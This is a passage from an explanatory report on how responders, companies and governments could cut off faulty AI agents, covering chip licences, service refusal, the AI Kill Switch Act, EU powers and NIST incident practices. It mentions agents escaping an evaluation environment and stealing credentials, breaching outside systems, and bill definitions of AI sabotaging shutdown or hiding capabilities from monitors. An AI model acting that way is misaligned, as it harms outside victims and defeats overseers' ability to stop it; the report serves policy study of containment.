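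The sensible order is therefore to cancel the stolen password first, since the hotel can do that alone, and look for the deployer afterwards.

### An open-weight model on private hardware

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot recall the copies. If someone runs one on a home computer, there is no deployer to contact and no inference engine that an outsider can control. Only the owner, or police who find the machine, can switch it off.

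A 2024 proposal by the Center for New American Security, a US think tank, would build the control into the chips. According to Axios, a chip would run only with a valid operating licence, so withdrawing the licence would shut the chip down. Versions of the technology exist, but the centre says they need hardening against determined tampering and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. Existing chips without the feature would keep working. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has also called for hardware kill switches, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*.

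Chip licences would also affect people who run private models for good reasons. If Hugging Face had needed someone else's permission to run the open-weight model it used to analyse the July attack, the analysis might have taken longer.

Cutting off an agent's internet access works if responders can find its connection, because an internet provider can suspend service to one household without affecting the neighbors. But suspension requires a legal basis and often court approval, and the agent's traffic may look like the owner's own browsing.

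Services remain the dependable layer of containment because they can refuse the agent wherever it runs, provided they recognise it. Revocation doesn't help if the agent never had a credential, so services need either a shared description of its behaviour or a rule to refuse agents without credentials.

### A deployer that will not act

Suppose the company behind Duval's assistant controls the agent but won't stop it, because its staff are asleep, it is bankrupt, or it is convinced that nothing is wrong. In June, OpenAI's staff similarly let a run continue after an alert.

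A supplier can often act instead. The developer that sells the assistant company its model could suspend the company's access. If the company rents its servers, the cloud provider could turn them off. Either step would stop every agent the company runs. All 100,000 customers would lose service because of one faulty agent, so the developer would have to be confident in the reports before suspending access.

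Services can act far more precisely by refusing `assistant-4.2:7f3a91` while still serving the company's other customers, without needing the company's consent. If the faulty agent changes identifiers, they can refuse everything the company signs. This has the same wide effect as the developer's suspension, but each service decides for itself.

This case is hardest when the deployer develops its own model and owns its data centres, because no upstream provider can then switch anything off. Services can still refuse the agents and internet providers can still block the company's addresses, but stopping the model itself would require a government with the legal power to order a shutdown.

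### Combining the layers

Combining layers helps most when they miss different agents. To illustrate with invented numbers, 900 of the 1,000 faulty agents discussed earlier might run at a deployer that responds, while the other 100 run on private computers.

| What responders do | Contacts per hour afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,000 |
| 90% of services refuse the agents | 600 |
| The deployer stops its 900 agents | 600 |
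| Both | 60 |

The last row applies if the private agents choose services at random. If they instead seek out services that ignore the notice, the total stays at 600 because both layers miss the same agents.

Refusing unidentified agents by default could close part of that gap. A blocklist requires notifying every service about every faulty agent, and the agent can still get into any service the notice hasn't reached. Under default refusal, an operator has to obtain a credential before the agent can do anything, so even a service that hasn't been notified of the incident rejects an agent without one. This shifts the burden from the services to the operators, who know what they are running. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues that organisations should admit only registered agents, though it lists participants outside its framework among the design's limits.

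Control Room already applies the same principle inside OpenAI, where an engine needs a positive answer before it serves a job. This works because OpenAI can require every job to register. On the open web, a service that requires credentials also turns away sound agents that lack them. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is faulty and has no credentials. If 5 percent of agents have credentials, the service turns away 9,500 agents to stop the faulty one. If 95 percent have them, it turns away 500. Today's share is much closer to 5 percent, which supports the 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues to let agents without IDs keep using services for now.

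Refusing unidentified agents would also burden people. Many agents look like ordinary browsers, so a service can't reliably refuse the unidentified ones unless human visitors also prove something about themselves. Someone who reads a health forum through Tor would have to show a credential or leave. Anonymous credentials would help, but an issuer would still have to decide who gets one, and people without the required device, paid account or identity document would be shut out.

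A milder rule would let anyone read without a credential and require one only before a visitor posts, pays or sends a large number of requests. That would have stopped an unidentified agent from posting the same question 300 times on the travel forum. It would probably not have stopped the agent that got into the Medicare portal, which required no account. A service with sensitive data behind a public page would have to fix the flaw that exposes the data, or require a credential from every visitor and lose the anonymous ones.

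## Who may order a cut-off across many platforms?

Nobody can order every service that an agent uses to refuse it. Services, issuers, deployers, courts and regulators each control only part of what the agent depends on. A bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order the largest AI companies to stop their models, which would halt those companies' agents everywhere. Stopping agents that run on other models would still depend on private companies acting on each other's warnings.

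### What each party controls

Suppose Claire Duval's agent is again booking and cancelling hundreds of rooms, and the hotel platform wants the airline, the train operator and the travel forum to refuse the agent too. The platform can block the agent on its own site and ask the assistant company and the issuer to act, but it has no power over the airline, the train operator or the forum.

A court has more power to enforce a cut-off, but its order doesn't reach many more platforms. Under US federal rules, an injunction binds the parties to the case and people who knowingly act together with them. The hotel platform would normally have to bring the airline and the forum into the case to bind them. Courts can also delay a cut-off, as the restraining order against DigiCert did in 2024.

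| Who | What they can do now | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Relying service | Refuse an agent on its own site | Other services |
| Issuer | Withdraw credentials it granted | Other issuers' credentials, and services that never check |
| Deployer or model developer | Stop the model or suspend an account | Agents on other companies' models |
| Court | Bind the parties to a case | Services outside the case, and most companies abroad |
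| US Commerce Department | Restrict foreign access to a model, as with Fable 5 | The services that agents use |
| European Commission | Have a model withdrawn from the EU market | Other markets, and the services that agents use |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Order federal civilian agencies to disconnect a product | Private companies |

The same question comes up inside a single company. IT Brew asks who should shut down an agent built into business software, the vendor or the customer's head of IT. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, told the magazine that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today". He advises companies to control their own agents and keep outsiders' agents from abusing their systems. This is sensible advice for the hotel platform, but following it would not warn the airline.

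### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal for a public authority. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives on July 23. The terms below come from the sponsor's print of July 13.

The bill covers a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system, or a product built on one, whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
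- It offers that system to others, for example through an API.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

CISA would update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The company behind Duval's agent would probably be too small to qualify, but the developer of its model might be large enough.

A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, and shut the system down. It would also have to be able to suspend specific accounts, users or "use patterns" that the company or DHS had identified as a risk. A use pattern might be as narrow as the earlier rule about Lumen 3 in old releases of TripKit, if the developer could recognise TripKit from the requests it sends. This part of the bill requires only the ability to suspend, so outside an emergency a company might be free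 to ignore a pattern that DHS had identified.

DHS could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
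- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

The second kind has a high damage threshold, but the fourth has none. Duval's agent would cause far less than $100 million in damage, yet DHS might argue that endless bookings were a goal nobody intended. The main protection against overuse is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

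An incident must also have already occurred, so a credible warning would not be enough. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a broader power, over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July agents were being evaluated. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so DHS could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped that environment. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined. The September run was training, so the exclusion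 probably wouldn't have applied to it.

### Graduated steps, penalties and review

When CISA writes the rules, it must consider graduated responses, from throttling the system or limiting users' access to disabling one capability, suspending the system or shutting it down. It must also consider moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version of the system, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The backup option would greatly help a hospital whose agents assign beds, but the bill does not guarantee it.

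After an emergency order, the company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify affected operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS must verify compliance, for example through an audit or inspection, and report to Congress. The penalty for defying an emergency order is up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the maximum rate, a company at the $500 million threshold could owe a full year's revenue from the system after 25 days. The penalty for other violations is up to $2 million a day.

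No judge approves the order in advance. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. DHS then has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

Only the covered company has these rights. If DHS ordered the developer of Lumen 3 to suspend the model, the assistant company and Duval would both lose service, but neither could use the bill's appeal process. They would have to rely on the developer to appeal, and it might choose not to in order to stay on good terms with DHS.

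Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. That is too slow for containment, but it would have halved OpenAI's 30-day wait in the Medicare case if the access had counted as a covered incident. The report would have gone only to DHS.

### Where the bills stand

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, after which he would have to introduce it again. Even if it became law on January 2, the first rules would not be due until April.

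In the Senate, Senator John Kennedy proposed a different design. His AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to install a shutdown capability but let them decide whether to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. He feared that an open-ended mandate would reach ordinary software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds would address much of that objection. Kennedy's bill would also have done little about the June warning at OpenAI, when staff could have stopped the run but chose not to.

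Another House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike Lieu's bill, it would allow action before an incident. The Stop Rogue AI Act, also a House bill, would direct NIST, the US standards institute, to write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, and granting and revoking their access, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). It would not give anyone the power to order a revocation, but shared standards would make one easier to carry out.

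Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks lawmakers should require monitoring instead of shutdown switches, because AI systems do not yet take over computers in ways that prevent shutdown. The 2026 incidents partly support him, since detection usually took longer than stopping the agents. But monitoring would not settle who has the authority to act on an alert.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and some Republicans may support limits on AI. President Trump has resisted measures he thinks could hold the industry back, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary and relies mainly on internal and external auditors.

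### Powers already in force

The European Commission has a stronger legal basis than any US agency for acting against a model. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. It can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

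These powers apply to products, and using them usually takes time. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and except in urgent cases it normally gives the provider at least ten working days to respond before it decides. The Commission could have Lumen 3 withdrawn from the EU market, but not elsewhere, and Article 93 does not let it order an airline to refuse a single agent.

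CISA can act much faster, but its authority is narrower. In December 2020, after attackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds Orion, a network management product, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately and report back by noon the next day. Like the TripKit rule, the order cut off specific versions of a product across many organisations. CISA could do this because the law gives DHS authority over those agencies' information security. It could probably use the same power to make agencies' websites refuse a faulty class of agent, but private services could ignore the order.

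### Voluntary practices

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They recommend that companies automatically shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones, revoke the credentials the agents accessed and notify the organisations they harmed, according to a National Law Review article by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The practices are not mandatory, but the firm expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could give them some force in lawsuits.

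The practices apply to what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. They exclude behaviour that an attacker causes through prompt injection, because the agencies treat it as instructed. This distinction may help a developer study its model's behaviour, but it is not much use to a forum that needs to stop 300 identical posts whatever caused them.

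A co-founder of the security firm Mitiga criticised the practices in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The co-founder counts about 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, and estimates the real number at more than 80. About half reached an outside party. None of these victims was training or evaluating an agent, so the practices were not mainly written for them. The recommended monitoring covers the model, its scaffold, the host computer and the network, but not identity systems such as OAuth grants and API tokens. The advice on revocation covers only credentials "under the organization's control", so the victims have to find and cancel the rest.

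Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, but the gap is real. In July, OpenAI could not revoke the Hugging Face credentials that its agents had stolen. But the criticism is a little too broad, because the practices do tell companies to notify victims and share timelines with them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says the practices also refer to a separate government report on protecting identity tokens.

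Late notice can make revocation harder. Mitiga's co-founder says companies typically keep logs for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. After delays that long, a victim may have no record of which accounts the agent used, and so would have to replace every credential it might have touched.

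NIST reached a similar view of the technical problem at a May workshop with more than 400 participants. Its report identifies credential revocation and "authorization-scoped containment" as needing more attention, according to ExecutiveGov. Authorization-scoped containment means restricting what an agent may do wherever it acts, instead of isolating the computer it runs on. An agent with access to several connected services can keep acting through them after responders isolate a single machine.

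The report also notes that cloud companies, resellers and API platforms may control the records and the means of repair. Participants wanted contracts to settle in advance who must notify whom and who must provide evidence. The assistant company's contract, for example, could require its model supplier to answer an emergency call within 15 minutes. Participants also warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response but has set no deadline.

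### Private coordination

A private body can enforce revocation across borders, as the CA/Browser Forum does for website certificates. The forum sets a 24-hour deadline for serious cases, such as DigiCert's, and allows five days for most less serious ones. It cannot fine anyone, so it relies on browser makers to drop issuers that break its rules. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, an established issuer, after a series of compliance failures.

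Agent credentials have no equivalent of the browser. Each airline, hotel and forum decides which issuers to trust, so an issuer that ignored the rules would lose business only if many services dropped it separately. Companies like Cloudflare could play the browsers' role, which would make enforcement easier but give a few companies great power over whose agents can use the web.

The certificate deadlines would also be too slow. The 1,000 faulty agents in the earlier example would make 144,000 contacts within 24 hours. A rule for agents would need to work in minutes, at least for a temporary quarantine.

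Information-sharing centres are a looser model. In the United States, companies in banking, health care and other sectors use them to warn each other about attacks. Members decide what to do with a warning, so a mistake by one centre does not automatically cut anybody off. But agents cross sectors, so the airline might hear about Duval's agent from an aviation centre, while the travel forum probably belongs to no centre.

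AI developers have begun to share information too. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe sharing as an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and reporting as a formal notification to a government body. Neither sharing nor reporting includes the power to order a cut-off.

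### Four ways to assign the power

The power to order a cut-off could stay with each service or go to a consortium of issuers, a public authority, or an authority whose orders a court must review within days.

| Model | Speed | Reach | Accountability | Cross-border conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each service decides | Minutes at alert services, never at others | One service at a time | Users can complain to the service or leave | Little |
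| Issuers' consortium | Minutes, if it sets rules in advance | Every service that checks its credentials | Contracts, published rules and perhaps competition law | Moderate, since members answer to different governments |
| Public authority | Hours or longer | Companies under its jurisdiction | Legislature, and courts later | High |
| Authority with prompt court review | The same | The same | A judge checks each order within days | High |

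The next table uses the 1,000 faulty agents again, with invented delays.

| Who acts | Assumption | Contacts in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each service separately | Half of the services refuse the agents after an hour, the rest never do | 75,000 |
| Consortium | 90 percent of services refuse them after 25 minutes | 16,650 |
| Public authority | The deployer stops all the agents after six hours | 36,000 |
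| Consortium, then authority | Both of the last two | 5,850 |

**Each service decides.** This needs no new law and limits the damage from a bad decision. Amazon could block Muse while Shopify continued to serve it, and customers could choose between them. But small services often lack the staff to detect a faulty agent or judge a warning. They could delegate the decision by subscribing to a list they trust, as many email providers do to block spam senders. That speeds up the response, but whoever runs a popular list then has much of a consortium's power with fewer rules.

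**An issuers' consortium.** Issuers could agree in advance on common safeguards, such as two-party approval, so nobody would have to negotiate them during an incident. The consortium could act in many countries without a treaty. But its members might compete with the deployers whose agents they judge, and competitors who jointly refuse to deal with a company can break competition law. Objective criteria, published orders and an independent appeal panel would reduce that risk. A consortium can't affect agents that have no credentials, or force a deployer to stop a model.

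**A public authority.** A government can compel a deployer that refuses to act, the case private coordination handles worst. It can also weigh harm to hospitals or power companies that an issuer may not know about. However, DHS would have to consult two other officials and establish that an incident had occurred, which may take longer than six hours. An order also depends on the company to carry it out, as the German broadcaster DW noted about Lieu's bill. The larger danger is that a government could suspend its critics' agents and cite security reasons that outsiders can't check. Under the House bill, DHS must report each order to Congress, but nonpublic information from the company is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

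**An authority could order the cut-off, with court review within days.** Reviewing the order afterwards lets the authority act quickly. If a judge had to approve the order first and took three hours, the agents in the example would make another 18,000 contacts. EU rules already let police in an emergency request a person's name first and seek approval within 48 hours.

Under the House bill, an order stays in force unless the company challenges it and wins. If orders instead lapsed after 72 hours without a court's approval, the government would have to defend each one, and a mistaken order would last three days at most. Operators and smaller deployers should also be able to appear in court, because they may be harmed most and may know best what the agents were doing. But judges would have to assess technical and perhaps secret evidence quickly, and may simply defer to the authority. A court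 might also release agents that are still dangerous, so the authority would need a way to renew an order with new evidence.

Court review does not resolve conflicts between countries. If DHS ordered a US developer to shut down a model, European hospitals that depended on it would lose it too, and a US court might not hear from them. The order could be limited to agents serving US users, but the Fable 5 suspension showed that a limit is useless if nobody can check it. Credentials that recorded the operator's country would make narrower orders possible, but they would also make it easier for a government to single out foreign operators and for services to discriminate against them.
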